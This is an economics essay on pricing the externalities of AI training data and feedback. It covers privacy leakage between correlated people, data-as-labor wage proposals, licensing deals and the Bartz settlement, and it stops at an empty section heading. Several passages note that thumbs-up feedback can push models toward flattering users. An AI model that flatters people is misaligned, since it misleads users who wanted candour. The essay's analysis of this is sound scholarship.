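# Pricing the externalities of training data and feedback

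## What an externality of contributed data is

Developers train AI models, such as the ones behind ChatGPT and Claude, on material that people supply. Much of it is text that people wrote for other readers and put on the web. Some comes from workers whom developers pay to judge a model's answers, and some from ordinary users, who may click a thumbs-up without thinking of it as training a model. A contribution is anything a person supplies that a developer uses to train a model, whether text, images, records, conversations or ratings.

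Contributed data can affect people who had no part in supplying it. A medical record reveals something about the patient's relatives, and a novelist's books help a model produce stories that compete with other novelists' work. Economists call these side effects externalities. They have several standard remedies, most of which make somebody pay or get paid. It is much less clear whether applying those remedies to training data would also yield better data for teaching models to behave well.

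### Where contributions enter training

In pretraining, the first stage of training, a model learns to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) in a body of text. According to OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026), the text for that model was more than 10 trillion tokens long. The sources include crawled web pages, material from partner companies, work by hired professionals and text generated by other models. OpenAI may also use people's conversations with ChatGPT, subject to their settings and opt-outs.

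A model that has only been pretrained simply continues text. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) gives the example of a pretrained Llama model from Meta that was prompted with "The president of the united states in 2006 was". The model names George W. Bush, then continues with an executive order, a treaty on plant varieties and facts about the calendar for 2009. Tülu 3, which has gone through the later stages of training, answers the same prompt in two sentences.

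In those later stages, the developer first shows the model example questions with good answers. The developer then collects preference feedback, which is a person's judgment of which response is better. Many of these judgments are used to train a second model, the reward model, which predicts which responses people will prefer. The main model then writes answers, the reward model scores them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely.

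Human preference feedback comes mainly from data workers and users. Anthropic's system card for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 (2026) describes engaging workers through data-work platforms for "preference selection". According to Anthropic's *Public Summary of Training Content* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, a chat may be used in training if the user reports feedback on it, for instance with a thumbs button, or otherwise allows its use. Developers also have AI models judge responses, and Lambert notes that nobody outside the companies knows the balance between human and AI judgments in the latest models.

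### Four effects on other people

An externality is a cost or benefit that falls on someone outside a transaction and that the price does not reflect. Suppose a restaurant keeps its terrace open until midnight. The owner and the diners agree on a price for dinner, but the people trying to sleep upstairs have no say in it. Faivre and Cen (2026), in *Taxing Artificial Intelligence*, use the word mainly for costs of this kind but note that it can cover benefits too, and the benefits of training data are too large to leave out.

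A contribution can reveal information about others. When a woman uploads her DNA test, the developer learns something about her brother's risk of disease, which is usually a cost to him. Asking for consent does not solve this. As *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) points out, the harm to the brother comes from inference on data that his sister validly agreed to share. (Her upload also lowers the price his own data could fetch, an effect that economists have modelled formally.)

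Contributed data can also harm people who do similar work. An illustrator's drawings help an image model produce cheap pictures, and other illustrators lose commissions. It is disputable whether this is strictly an externality. Economists usually exclude losses that reach people only through market prices, because clients largely save what the illustrators lose in fees. Faivre and Cen accept that replacing workers is not in itself an externality. They think the creative case is clearer, since the model learned from creators' own unpaid work and the loss of income may discourage people from making new work. The second reason seems stronger, because clients would also lose if fewer new drawings were made.

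The third effect is an improvement in a tool that others use. A programmer who corrects a chatbot's faulty code may spare later users the same fault. Because one model can serve many people, the total benefit can be large even when each person gains very little.

Finally, a contribution can shift the model's behavior toward others. A user who rewards flattering answers with a thumbs-up nudges the model toward flattering everyone, including people who wanted candor, and for them the effect is negative. A rater who marks down insults has the opposite effect. Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues (2026), in *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment*, give this effect an exact definition. Train the model once on everybody's feedback and once without person *n*'s, and compare how well each version serves person *m*:

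$$\Gamma_{n,m} = U_m(\text{with } n) - U_m(\text{without } n)$$

Here $U_m$ is the welfare that *m* gets from the model's choices. A positive $\Gamma_{n,m}$ means that *n*'s participation helped *m*. The weighted sum of $\Gamma_{n,m}$ over everyone except *n* is *n*'s total effect on the others.

They also show that training on pooled, anonymous feedback balances these effects only on average, assuming a person's liking for a response is a weighted sum of its features. Total welfare would rise if some ratings were given more weight and fall if others were, but the method does not distinguish between them. To do so, a developer would need a record of who gave which rating. That record would itself reveal things about people, so measuring the fourth effect makes the first one worse.

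### Price, marginal contribution and value to society

The price a developer pays for a contribution, its marginal contribution to the model, and its value to society are three different quantities. The marginal contribution is how much the model's score changes when the developer adds or removes that one contribution. The value to society includes everyone's gains and losses, including those of strangers.

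The figures below are invented and describe two contributions to a medical model. Each point the model scores on a medical test is worth $1,000 to the developer, and for simplicity neither supplier has any costs.

| | Nurse's corrected answers about doses | Man's genetic record |
|---|---|---|
| Price paid | $0 | $100 |
| Marginal contribution | 0.3 points | 0.3 points |
| Worth of those points to the developer | $300 | $300 |
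| Effect on others | +$700 (patients avoid errors) | −$400 (relatives lose privacy) |
| Value to society | $1,000 | −$100 |

The marginal contributions are equal. The price ranks the two in the wrong order because the developer pays for the harmful record and gets the useful answers for free. The $100 does not appear in the bottom line because it only moves money from the developer to the man.

Suppose a second nurse had supplied the same answers. Removing either file alone would then leave the score unchanged, so each would have a marginal contribution of zero, although removing both would lower the score by 0.3 points. Oderinwale and Kazlauskas (2026) make the general point in *The Economics of AI Training Data* that a dataset's value depends on what else the buyer holds.

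They also collected the terms of actual deals, and the prices seem to reflect bargaining power more than the data's worth. Microsoft paid $5,000 a title for books from HarperCollins, split evenly between author and publisher, regardless of how much each book added to the model. Google pays Reddit about $60 million a year for posts whose authors receive nothing. Of 24 major deals, only 7 paid the people who created the data. *A New Theory of Value for Post-AGI Economics* (2026) likewise warns against inferring social value from market price, since the price depends on who holds which rights, how widely buyers can reuse the data and who bears the privacy risk.

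### Ways to internalize the effects

Internalization is any arrangement that makes those who cause an externality bear its cost or receive its benefit. The oldest proposal comes from the economist Arthur Pigou, who argued in 1920 for taxing activities that harm outsiders and subsidizing those that help them. In the example, a $400 tax on buying the genetic record would stop the sale, because the record is worth only $300 to the developer. If the nurse's next file would take $500 worth of time to write, the developer would not pay enough for it, but a $700 subsidy would make it worth writing.

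The government has to know those figures and observe the activity it taxes. Faivre and Cen think the harm to creators is harder to measure than a data center's electricity use, because the harm depends on how much creative work a model uses and is spread over many people. They doubt that privacy loss and discrimination should be priced at all, because a price suggests that some violation is acceptable.

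Charging people for shifting a model's behavior raises a different problem. Wojtowicz and colleagues study a training rule that guarantees each person a minimum level of welfare. Including someone who needs that protection can make everyone else worse off, which the formula above counts as a large negative effect on others. A Pigouvian tax on that effect would charge the people whom the rule protects.

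Many proposed AI taxes are not meant to change behavior. Faivre and Cen distinguish a corrective tax, which charges firms for a harmful activity so that they do less of it, from a redistributive one, which takes part of the gains and passes them to those who bore the costs. The two differ largely in their tax base, meaning what is taxed. A corrective tax needs a base that is closely tied to the harm and that the firm can reduce, and a rate near the cost of one more unit of harm. A redistributive tax can fall on profits or revenue, at a rate not tied to any particular harm. So a tax on the profits of image generators could support illustrators without changing developers' data practices. Much the same is true of a levy, a compulsory charge on AI developers that usually takes a share of revenue. An exemption for firms that pay creators would do more to change those practices. Basing it on the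 amount paid favors a few large licensing deals, while basing it on the number of creators paid favors many small ones.

In 1960, Ronald Coase offered an alternative to Pigou's tax. If the law clearly states who holds a right, and bargaining costs little, the parties can settle the matter themselves. If the relatives have a right to veto the sale of the genetic record, they will want at least $400 for their consent, more than the $300 at stake for the man and the developer. If the man has the right to sell, the relatives can pay him and the developer between $300 and $400 to call it off. The sale does not happen in either case, and who holds the right affects only whether the relatives must pay to prevent it. No official needs to know the figures, but the parties must know their own losses and find one another, and courts must enforce the result. A few relatives might manage this, but the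 millions of strangers about whom a model can draw inferences could not.

Collective bargaining replaces those millions of negotiations with one. A body that represented both the man and the relatives would have reason to weigh the $400 loss against the price. It would have to know what its members want, and be able to withhold their data and stop the developer from getting a close substitute elsewhere. Unions have had some success in securing payment. Journalists at *Le Monde* receive a quarter of the revenue from the newspaper's AI licensing, which Oderinwale and Kazlauskas credit to union leverage. But people outside the organization are not represented, and a deal that pays members well may not reduce the harm to outsiders.

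Governments can also pay directly for useful data and let anyone use it, as they do with the Protein Data Bank, a collection of the structures of biological molecules. Officials have to judge which data is worth the money and check that they get what they paid for, but they don't have to trace each contribution through a model. Public funding suits the nurse's answers well but doesn't address the problem with the genetic record.

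### Data quality that matters for alignment

These arrangements all aim to get costs and benefits right. Judging whether they would improve a model's conduct requires a separate standard, alignment-relevant data quality. This is how well training data lead a model to behave in ways that everyone affected, not only the contributor, could endorse on reflection.

Accuracy is only part of this. A leaked list of home addresses may be entirely accurate, but a model that gives them out to strangers is worse for having learned them. With preference feedback, there may be no correct answer to match. As Lambert observes, the response a rater chooses is often just better than the alternative shown, and both may be wrong.

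Honesty is not enough either, because a rater who prefers a flattering answer may be reporting that preference truthfully. Lambert counts flattery among the biases that can pass from ratings into the finished model, and attributes it to human tendencies that the instructions to raters often fail to anticipate. The words "on reflection" matter because someone who enjoyed hearing that a worrying symptom was nothing may wish a week later that the model had been blunter. "Everyone affected" includes other users, who get the flattery without having asked for it.

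The definition is hard to apply in practice because no test measures what people could endorse on reflection. Any payment for quality has to rely on a proxy, such as a test score or agreement among raters, and people will supply whatever earns the payment. Some payments also would not change the data. Compensating illustrators for lost commissions leaves the same drawings in the training set, whereas a tax on buying genetic records would keep some of them out.

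## A two-person data market in which privacy is underpriced

When a woman uploads her DNA test, her brother's test becomes worth less to a buyer because the buyer already knows much of what it would show. *Too Much Data* (Acemoglu, Makhdoumi and colleagues, 2022) models this effect mathematically. In the model, a platform can offer a price that everyone accepts and still leave all the sellers worse off than if nobody had sold.

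### The model

Each person *i* has a type $X_i$, a number that the platform wants to know, such as the person's risk of a disease. Types follow a normal distribution with mean zero, and different people's types may be correlated. A person's data is a noisy measure of their type, $S_i = X_i + Z_i$, where $Z_i$ is independent noise with variance 1.

Before the platform buys anything, its best guess of $X_i$ is zero, and its expected squared error is the variance $\sigma_i^2$. Data from *i*, or from anyone whose type is correlated with *i*'s, reduces that error. The leaked information about *i* is the size of the reduction:

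$$I_i(a) = \sigma_i^2 - \min_{\hat{x}_i} E\left[(X_i - \hat{x}_i(S_a))^2\right]$$

Here *a* lists who sells, $S_a$ is the sellers' data and $\hat{x}_i$ is the platform's estimate. If the variance is 1, leaked information ranges from 0, when the platform has learned nothing, to 1, when it knows the type exactly.

The platform earns 1 for each unit of information leaked about anyone, minus what it pays for data. Person *i* loses $v_i$, her value of privacy, for each unit leaked about her, whether it came from her own data or someone else's. The platform gains more from each unit than she loses if $v_i$ is below 1, and less if $v_i$ is above 1, in which case society would be better off if the platform knew less about her.

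The platform offers each person a price, which they can accept or reject. Everyone decides at the same time. An outcome is an equilibrium if nobody could do better by changing only their own decision. Some sets of prices allow more than one equilibrium, and the model assumes people reach the one the platform prefers.

The lowest price that person *i* will accept covers only the extra leakage that her own sale causes:

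$$p_i = v_i\left[I_i(i\text{ sells}) - I_i(i\text{ refuses})\right]$$

The other people's decisions stay fixed in this comparison. The more of them sell, the less her own data adds, and the less the platform has to pay her. (The technical name for this property is submodularity, and most of the paper's results follow from it.)

### A worked example

Suppose there are two people, Ana and Beth. Both types have variance 1. Ana's value of privacy is 0.5 and Beth's is 2.

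If their types were unrelated, the market would work well. Each person's data would leak 0.5 about its owner and be worth 0.5 to the platform. Ana would sell hers for 0.25, while Beth would want 1.00 and so would keep hers.

Now let the correlation be 0.9. To find what one person's data leaks about a type, square the covariance between the two and divide by the variance of the data, which is 1 + 1 = 2. Ana's data still leaks 1/2 = 0.5 about Ana, but it also leaks 0.9²/2 = 0.405 about Beth. When both sell, the platform combines the two sources, and the leakage about each person is

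$$\begin{pmatrix}1 & 0.9\end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix}2 & 0.9\\ 0.9 & 2\end{pmatrix}^{-1}\begin{pmatrix}1\\ 0.9\end{pmatrix} = \frac{2}{4-0.81} \approx 0.627$$

So if Ana is selling, Beth's own sale raises the leakage about Beth by 0.222, from 0.405 to 0.627. The same is true for Ana if Beth is selling. The platform can therefore pay Ana 0.5 × 0.222 = 0.111 and Beth 2 × 0.222 = 0.444. Each price is less than half of what it would be without the correlation.

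The table compares the platform's options, assuming it always pays the lowest price that works. Each person's result is the payment received minus the loss of privacy. Total surplus is the sum of the three results, so payments cancel out. Figures are rounded.

| Who sells | Platform pays | Platform's profit | Ana's result | Beth's result | Total surplus |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
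| Ana only | 0.250 | 0.655 | 0 | −0.810 | −0.155 |
| Beth only | 1.000 | −0.095 | −0.203 | 0 | −0.298 |
| Both | 0.555 | 0.699 | −0.203 | −0.810 | −0.313 |

The platform makes the most when both sell, which is also the worst outcome for the three of them together. Beth accepts 0.444 even though she loses 2 × 0.627 = 1.254 from the leakage, because she would lose 0.810 of that anyway through Ana's data. The price therefore understates her loss by almost two thirds. Acemoglu and colleagues conclude that selling data at a low price, or failing to protect it, is not good evidence that people care little about privacy.

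### Refusing together

Both refusing is also an equilibrium at these prices. If Beth refuses, Ana would lose 0.25 in privacy by selling and receive only 0.111, so she refuses too. If Ana refuses, Beth would lose 1.00 and receive 0.444 if she sold. Both women prefer this outcome because each ends with zero instead of a loss. Only the model's assumption that the platform gets its preferred equilibrium rules it out.

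That assumption matters less than it might seem. The platform could offer Ana slightly more than 0.25, which she would accept whatever Beth did. Its profit would be about 0.655 if it bought only Ana's data and about 0.560 if it also bought Beth's for 0.444, so it would do better to buy only Ana's. Beth would then lose 0.810 without selling anything, even if she and Ana had agreed to reject the original prices.

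An agent who acted for both women would refuse to sell. Their joint loss from selling both sets of data is 0.313 + 1.254 = 1.567, and the platform's gain before payments is only 1.254, so no price could satisfy both sides. The agent should not sell Ana's data alone either, because the women would lose 0.25 + 0.81 = 1.06 and the platform would gain only 0.905 before payment. But the agent must be able to stop Ana from selling separately. The platform could offer her as much as 0.905, which would leave her with a net gain of 0.655. Beth would have to match that gain to keep Ana in the arrangement, and she would be better off doing so, because she would lose 0.81 if Ana sold.

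### When the market is efficient

The market reaches the best possible outcome if everyone with a value of privacy above 1 has a type uncorrelated with everyone else's. Correlation among people who care less about privacy does not reduce total surplus. It lowers the prices they receive for their data, which only moves money from them to the platform.

Acemoglu and colleagues prove that when a person who places a high value on privacy resembles someone who places a low value on it, the outcome is inefficient if the high values are high enough. In the example, it is efficient for both women to sell if Beth's value of privacy is below about 1.29. Between 1.29 and 2.20, the platform still buys from both, although buying from Beth is inefficient. Above 2.20, it buys only from Ana, whose data still reveals information about Beth.

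The market can also fail when everyone values privacy highly. Suppose Ana valued her privacy as much as Beth does. At a correlation of 0.9, the platform would buy from both even if each valued her privacy at 2.8 times what the information was worth to the platform. It would also pay less in total for both sets of data than for one.

Competition between platforms does not reliably help. In their slides on the model, Acemoglu, Makhdoumi and colleagues (2021) give two cases in which a second platform leads the two users to join different platforms. This is good for Beth if she values privacy very highly, because Ana's platform no longer learns anything about Beth that it can use. When Beth's value of privacy is 10, total surplus rises from about −3.4 to 0.25. When it is 0.5, like Ana's, total surplus falls from 0.627 to 0.5 because each platform has only one person's data.

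### Taxes and a trusted mediator

A tax set separately for each person can restore the best outcome. It has to be prohibitive for people whose sales do more harm than good, and zero for everyone else. Acemoglu and colleagues consider this impractical because the tax authority would need to know so much about each person.

A uniform tax needs less information, but its rate has to be chosen well because it can stop good sales along with bad ones. In the example, a tax of more than 0.655 per sale would close the market and raise total surplus from −0.313 to zero. If the market also included two people who value their privacy at 0.5 and whose data is unrelated to anyone else's, their sales would add 0.25 each, and total surplus before the tax would be 0.187. The same tax would stop their sales too and reduce the total to zero. A tax of 0.1 would stop only Beth's sale and raise the total to 0.345.

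The paper proposes a mediator who collects everybody's data and removes the correlations before passing anything on. The mediator multiplies the list of data by the inverse of the covariance matrix of the types and releases only the sellers' entries. With two people, Ana's entry becomes a multiple of $S_{Ana} - 0.9\,S_{Beth}$, which has no correlation with Beth's type. If Beth refuses to sell, the platform now learns nothing about her, so it would have to pay her the full 1.254 to buy from both.

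The paper seems to miss a drawback of the mediator. It states that the leakage about sellers stays the same, which is true when everyone sells. But when only Ana sells, a direct calculation gives a leakage about her of 0.018 instead of 0.5, because the two women are so alike that removing the information about Beth from Ana's data removes nearly all the information about Ana. Total surplus in the example is then about 0.009, which is much better than −0.313 but hardly better than closing the market. The mediator should be more useful where people resemble each other less.

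The mediator must also hold the data of people who refused to sell, because it needs Beth's data to clean Ana's. Acemoglu and colleagues acknowledge that the scheme depends on complete trust in the mediator and leave open how to secure that trust.

### Why a data broker need not pay for harm to others

Bergemann, Bonatti and Gan (2020), in *The Economics of Social Data*, reach a similar result about prices in a model with an intermediary, such as a data broker. The intermediary buys data from consumers and sells it to a producer, who uses it to set prices. It also shares the data with the consumers, who may learn something about what a product is worth to them. A consumer who refuses to sell her own data can still learn from other people's.

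The intermediary only has to pay each consumer for the difference that her own data makes to her:

$$m_i = \tfrac{3}{8}\left[G(X) - G(X_{-i})\right]$$

$G(X)$ is the share of the variation in consumer $i$'s willingness to pay that the producer can predict from everyone's data, and $G(X_{-i})$ is the share it can predict without hers. If selling her data harms other consumers, the payment to her does not change, and they receive nothing for the harm.

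Suppose all consumers value a product equally and already know its worth to them almost exactly. The producer can then learn nearly everything about any one consumer from other people's data, so each consumer is paid almost nothing for their own. With this data, the producer can charge more when consumers value the product more, and less when they value it less. The average price stays the same, but each consumer loses about 0.375 in the model's units. The intermediary collects the producer's gain of about 0.25, so the trade is profitable even though it makes society poorer.

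The market can also block data sharing that would raise total surplus. Suppose patients are trying a new therapy whose value differs from person to person, but a shared health shock causes them all to misjudge it in the same way. By pooling their data, they could identify and correct the common error. If there are many patients and their own judgments are very poor, this would add about 0.375 per person to total surplus. But the producer cannot predict what a patient will pay without her own data. The intermediary would therefore have to pay each patient 0.375 for data that it could sell for 0.25, so the trade does not take place.

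So the effect on others can be good or bad, and a broker can trade too much data or too little. Acemoglu and colleagues find only oversharing because their model leaves out what people might learn from one another's data.

In both models, the underpayment gets worse as the number of people grows. Suppose 100 people in Acemoglu and colleagues' model have exactly the same type and a value of privacy of 2. The platform can buy all their data for about 0.02 in total, although together they lose about 198 and the platform gains only 99. In Bergemann and colleagues' model, if the intermediary removes names from the data, the payment to each consumer approaches zero as the market grows, while the intermediary's profit rises in proportion to the number of consumers. Bergemann and colleagues conclude that a legal right to control one's own data is not enough and suggest consumer unions as one possible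 response.

### The case that firms share too little

Jones and Tonetti (2019), in *Nonrivalry and the Economics of Data*, worry about the opposite problem, that data is shared too little. Data is nonrival, meaning one firm's use of it leaves just as much for everyone else. If a hospital trains a program to detect skin cancer on its patients' images, other hospitals can train on the same images without depriving the first of them. Every restriction on sharing therefore wastes some of the data's potential value.

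In their model, each firm's sales generate data, and data makes firms more productive. A firm that sells its data can keep using it, but the sale makes it easier for a rival to replace the firm. Firms that own the data therefore tend to hoard it. Consumers dislike having their data used but do not care which firm survives, so they sell the data more widely if they own it.

Jones and Tonetti illustrate this with a numerical example. The last column measures welfare in terms of consumption, so a value of 0.925 means that people are as well off as they would be in the best outcome with 7.5 percent less consumption.

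| Arrangement | Share of a firm's data that other firms use | Welfare |
|---|---|---|
| Best outcome | 56% | 1 |
| Consumers own the data | 49% | 0.995 |
| Firms own the data | 13% | 0.925 |
| The law bans data sales | 0% | 0.396 |

Firms that own data also use all of it, whereas in the best outcome they would use 56 percent. So customers can have too little privacy from the firm they deal with, while other firms learn too little.

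The large figure for a ban depends on the number of firms. In the example, roughly 100,000 firms can all learn from one another, which about doubles consumption. With five firms, the same formula gives a gain of only about 12 percent, even if they share everything. Jones and Tonetti present the numbers to illustrate the forces at work, not as estimates for the US economy.

The good result for consumer ownership depends on an assumption that *Too Much Data* rejects. In Jones and Tonetti's model, a person's loss of privacy depends only on how much of her own data firms use. Other people's sales don't expose her, so she weighs her full loss of privacy when she decides whether to sell. Beth can't do this, because someone else's sale exposes her. To show that people will give up privacy for little in return, Jones and Tonetti cite an experiment in which most of the MIT students surveyed were willing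 to hand over three close friends' email addresses for a free pizza. But the students were giving up their friends' privacy, and the friends were offered nothing.

*Too Much Data* leaves out the gains from reuse. In its model, the only benefit of data is a platform's predictions about its users, and no other firm can learn from it. The two papers therefore disagree less than their conclusions suggest. Society probably shares too much data that mainly identifies or predicts particular people, and too little that mainly helps solve general problems. Medical images can do both, which makes them a hard case.

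### How far this applies to training models

The idea that one person's data exposes another applies well to training data. The exposure can be direct, as when someone uploads a family's emails, or it can come through a pattern that a model learns from similar people. As an extreme example of direct exposure, Acemoglu and colleagues mention Cambridge Analytica, a political consulting firm that obtained information on about 50 million Facebook users through 270,000 who had downloaded an app.

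Chatbot users probably also have little incentive to refuse. A user who opts out of training prevents the developer from learning what is peculiar to that user's conversations, but not what it can learn from millions of similar ones. If that protection is small, a minor inconvenience may deter even people who care a great deal about privacy.

In *Too Much Data*, the platform makes money only by predicting individuals, so any privacy reduces its revenue. Developers of general-purpose models, by contrast, mostly want what many people's data has in common, such as grammar, programming methods or the symptoms of a disease. They could often remove names and rare personal details without making the model much less useful. *How Good Are Privacy Guarantees*, by Acemoglu, Fallah and colleagues, studies a problem closer to the one these developers face. It describes a way of masking and shuffling data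 that reveals as little as possible about individuals for a given amount of information about what they have in common. Where this is feasible, privacy may cost much less than in the example of Ana and Beth.

The bargaining also differs. Ana and Beth each receive an offer they can refuse. People whose public writing ends up in a web crawl usually receive no offer, so the price is zero whatever they would have asked for. Higher prices would not help them unless they first had a right to refuse. The benefit Beth can get from competition is also doubtful here, because it depends on her being able to avoid the platform that has Ana's data, and a language model can make inferences about people who have never used it.

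Nonrivalry clearly applies, because any number of developers can train on the same text. The incentive to hoard probably does too, especially for records of users' conversations, which could help a rival catch up. But only a few companies train the most advanced models, so the gains from sharing among them may be closer to the figure for five firms than to the one for 100,000.

These economic models largely leave out whether the data would teach an AI model to behave well. In *Too Much Data*, data is better only if it predicts people's types more accurately, which is what harms Beth. A higher price that kept her records out of training would make an AI model less able to reveal her secrets, but it wouldn't stop a user from giving a thumbs-up to flattery. That user loses no privacy by giving the rating and may be glad to do it for free, so paying users in full for their lost privacy would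 change neither the rating nor its effect on everyone else.

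## The proposal to pay users for data as labor

The proposal known as data as labor would pay people according to how much their contributions are worth to the companies that use them, rather than how much privacy people lose by contributing. The computer scientist Jaron Lanier made the case for it in his 2013 book *Who Owns the Future?*. In 2018, Lanier, the economist Glen Weyl and three co-authors developed the idea in a short paper, and Weyl and the legal scholar Eric Posner gave it a chapter in their book *Radical Markets*. ChatGPT did not exist yet, so they had mainly Google and Facebook in mind.

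### The case for a data wage

Lanier objected to the barter in which people get free search engines and social networks and companies get people's data for free. Even if the exchange is fair on average, nobody earns more for supplying useful data than for supplying worthless data. He also thought that the proceeds accumulate in a few companies, which he called siren servers. Dyson and Lanier name four of them in *Share the Digital Wealth*: Apple, Amazon, Facebook and Google.

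Arrieta Ibarra, Goff and colleagues (2018), in *Should We Treat Data as Labor?*, trace the problem to a habit of treating data as capital. On that view, data is a by-product of people enjoying themselves, the company that collects it owns it, and the profits reward the company's enterprise. If data were treated as labor, it would belong to the users, who would be paid to encourage them to produce more and better data. They admit that the contrast is too sharp, because firms have to record and organize the data, and AI also needs computers and programmers. They claim only that the users' fair share is more than negligible.

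The next step in the argument is that the companies can keep the price at zero because there are so few of them. A buyer with this power, called a monopsonist, pays less than a competitive buyer would and accepts somewhat less in return. How much less it pays depends on how strongly supply responds to pay. If a 10 percent raise brings in only 5 percent more work, the most profitable wage is a third of what the last bit of work is worth to the buyer. Arrieta Ibarra and colleagues cite an experiment on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks, in which a 1 percent raise brought in well under 1 percent more work. They found an even weaker response in their own research on a Microsoft program that rewards Bing searches with loyalty points.

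This evidence suggests that companies could pay users very little and still get their data. But if people hardly search more when the reward goes up, a fair wage would produce little extra data and would mainly move money from companies to users. The claim that wages would make AI better therefore depends on wages improving the data's quality, which these measurements did not cover.

Arrieta Ibarra and colleagues argue that data quality suffers because the people who know most have the least reason to contribute. Companies either hire strangers to label material they know little about or coax feedback out of knowledgeable users as part of a free service, as the language app Duolingo did. Data about shopping and entertainment is plentiful, but data about skilled work stays inside firms that will not give it away. In 2018 they thought this might explain why AI had raised productivity so little.

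*Should we treat data as labor?* identifies three sources of pressure on the dominant companies. One is competition from companies that depend less on free data and might pay for it in order to catch up. The paper mentions that Microsoft, where Lanier and Weyl both worked, could benefit. Another is a data labor union that controls access to its members' data and can strike by cutting off that access. On a social network, friends would discourage each other from breaking the strike. The union could also certify the quality of members' data and help them earn more. The third is regulation, including rights to withdraw data or move it to a competitor, and labor law adapted to work that people do while consuming something. In a summary for the Brookings Institution with the same title, Lanier and Weyl ask how a minimum wage would apply to work that people enjoy.

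### How much users could earn

OpenAI's annualized revenue was about $50 billion at the end of November 2026, according to Fortune's *OpenAI's revenue growth rate is reportedly stagnating* (December 2026). The company's *DevDay 2026 Recap* (September 2026) reports 1.2 billion weekly users. If OpenAI paid all of this revenue to those users, each would get about $42 a year, or 80 cents a week.

Posner and Weyl had a much larger AI industry in mind, and the best-known figure for the proposal is also much larger. Lanier has suggested that a household of four could gain $20,000 a year. At $5,000 a person, that comes to about $1.7 trillion for the whole US population, or 34 times OpenAI's revenue. Payments that large are possible under generous assumptions. If AI made up a tenth of a $30 trillion economy and data contributors received two thirds of that, the household would get about $23,500. Two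 thirds is roughly labor's traditional share of income. But that share normally covers everyone who works in an industry, including the programmers, so assuming that data contributors would get all of it seems far too optimistic.

Even the $42 is an average, and a market would not pay it. A developer deciding whether to pay one more person will consider what that person's data would add, which is close to nothing when a billion others already contribute. A rough calculation gives a sense of the gap. Oderinwale and Kazlauskas report that a model's performance improves as a power of the amount of data, typically with an exponent between 0.3 and 0.5. Suppose that all of OpenAI's revenue depended on users' data and followed a curve of this kind:

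$$V(N) = \$50\text{ billion} \times \left(1 - N^{-0.3}\right)$$

Here *N* is the number of contributing users. When *N* is 1.2 billion, one more user adds about 2 cents a year. That amount falls to less than a tenth of a cent if the exponent is 0.5 instead of 0.3.

On the same assumptions, a strike would have to be almost total. If half the users withheld their data, the developer would lose about $22 million a year, or less than 4 cents per striker. If 99 percent did, it would lose about $282 million, or 24 cents per striker. (They would do far more damage by cancelling their subscriptions.)

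Arrieta Ibarra and colleagues would probably dispute the formula. They accept that extra data eventually adds little to any single task. But more data also makes harder tasks possible, and if those tasks are worth more, the value of additional data may fall only slowly or even rise. The marginal value would then be much closer to the average. They offer little evidence for this beyond the dominance of a few large firms, which could have other causes.

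The formula also wrongly treats users as interchangeable. A few thousand people who speak a rare language or practice an unusual trade could have leverage if nobody else can supply the same data. In The Jakarta Post's *Should people be paid for sharing their personal data online* (2019), Weyl suggests unions of people with particular kinds of data, such as records of travel or shopping. He also complains that fair pay is hard to get when "all these other people are consenting to do it for free".

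A platform might also recover the wage by raising its price. *It is far from clear that requiring payments for data makes sense* (2018), a post on the economics blog Digitopoly, describes a monopolist that can charge for its service. Suppose the service is worth $10 a month to a user, and giving up her data costs her the equivalent of $2, so the monopolist charges her $8. If the law then makes it pay her $3 for the data, she is willing to pay $11 for the service, so it charges her $11 and nobody is better or worse off.

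A platform can recover what it pays users for data only if it can raise its price, and a free service would have to start charging or offer less. More importantly, a platform can require users to supply a certain amount of data, but it can't as easily require them to take care. If it paid more for careful answers than for careless ones, users would still have a reason to be careful, even if higher fees offset the average payment. The platform's ability to recover payments is therefore a stronger objection to wages as a source of income than to wages as an incentive.

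### Who gets paid now

In publicly known deals, developers mostly buy from companies that already hold a lot of material. Whether the people who made it get a share depends largely on their rights. Reddit's terms of service let the company license users' posts, so it can sell Google access to those posts without paying the users. HarperCollins had to involve its authors, who get half of Microsoft's fee for each title. Authors are also in a better position to negotiate because a book is a large, clearly defined contribution, while few people would negotiate over a single Reddit comment.

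Oderinwale and Kazlauskas list 24 deals and count 17 of them as not paying the original creators, but their list gives a plain "no" for only nine. These include News Corp's deal with OpenAI, worth more than $250 million over five years, and a $200 million deal for anonymized patient and genetic data from the health company Tempus. In the other cases the answer is partial or unclear, or the question hardly applies, as with Salesforce's purchase of a software company. Both researchers work at Open Data Labs, and Kazlauskas co-founded Vana, a network on which people pool their data and sell access to it. They have a commercial interest in the view that existing deals shortchange creators.

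Creators who are paid receive little for small works. Independent musicians receive between €0.30 and €2 a track, and video makers between $1 and $4 a minute for unpublished footage.

The closest thing to data labor today is work that developers commission to train AI. Mercor, a company that connects AI developers with experts who write and judge training material, had annualized revenue of about $450 million in 2025. In *The economic impact of the data annotation industry*, Oxford Economics estimates that the US market for labeling and judging data was worth between $2.7 billion and $5.0 billion in 2024 and supported nearly 200,000 "flexible earning opportunities" and 9,000 full-time jobs. That averages about $13,000 to $24,000 per opportunity or job, before intermediaries take their share.

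Developers seem to accept part of the argument about quality, since they pay experts for material they cannot get for free. But they began paying without data unions or new ownership rights, and they pay for work they have ordered, whereas they receive ordinary users' conversations whether or not anyone pays for them.

### What the Bartz settlement priced

Authors obtained a much larger sum through a lawsuit. In September 2025 Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle *Bartz v. Anthropic*, a class action by authors and publishers. Oderinwale and Kazlauskas, who include the settlement in their list of deals, put it at about $3,000 a book. This is not necessarily the price of training a model on a book, although HarperCollins's price of $5,000 is not far off.

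But the judge, William Alsup, had ruled in June 2025 that training on the books was fair use, which requires neither permission nor payment. The authors still had a claim because Anthropic had downloaded millions of pirated books and kept them in a permanent library. US law allows damages of $750 to $150,000 for each work infringed, so a trial could have cost Anthropic far more than it agreed to pay. The $3,000 reflects that risk, not how much a book improved the model.

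The same ruling allowed Anthropic to buy printed books, scan them and train on the scans. A second-hand copy might cost $10, and a model would learn the same from it as from a pirated copy, which cost $3,000 in the settlement. Developers therefore have a strong reason to buy books rather than pirate them, but authors gain no reason to write books that would improve a model. The settlement also required Anthropic to delete the pirated files, whereas a licence would have let it keep using them. Because the parties settled, no higher court reviewed the fair use ruling, and courts in other cases may rule differently.

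### Whether using a platform is work

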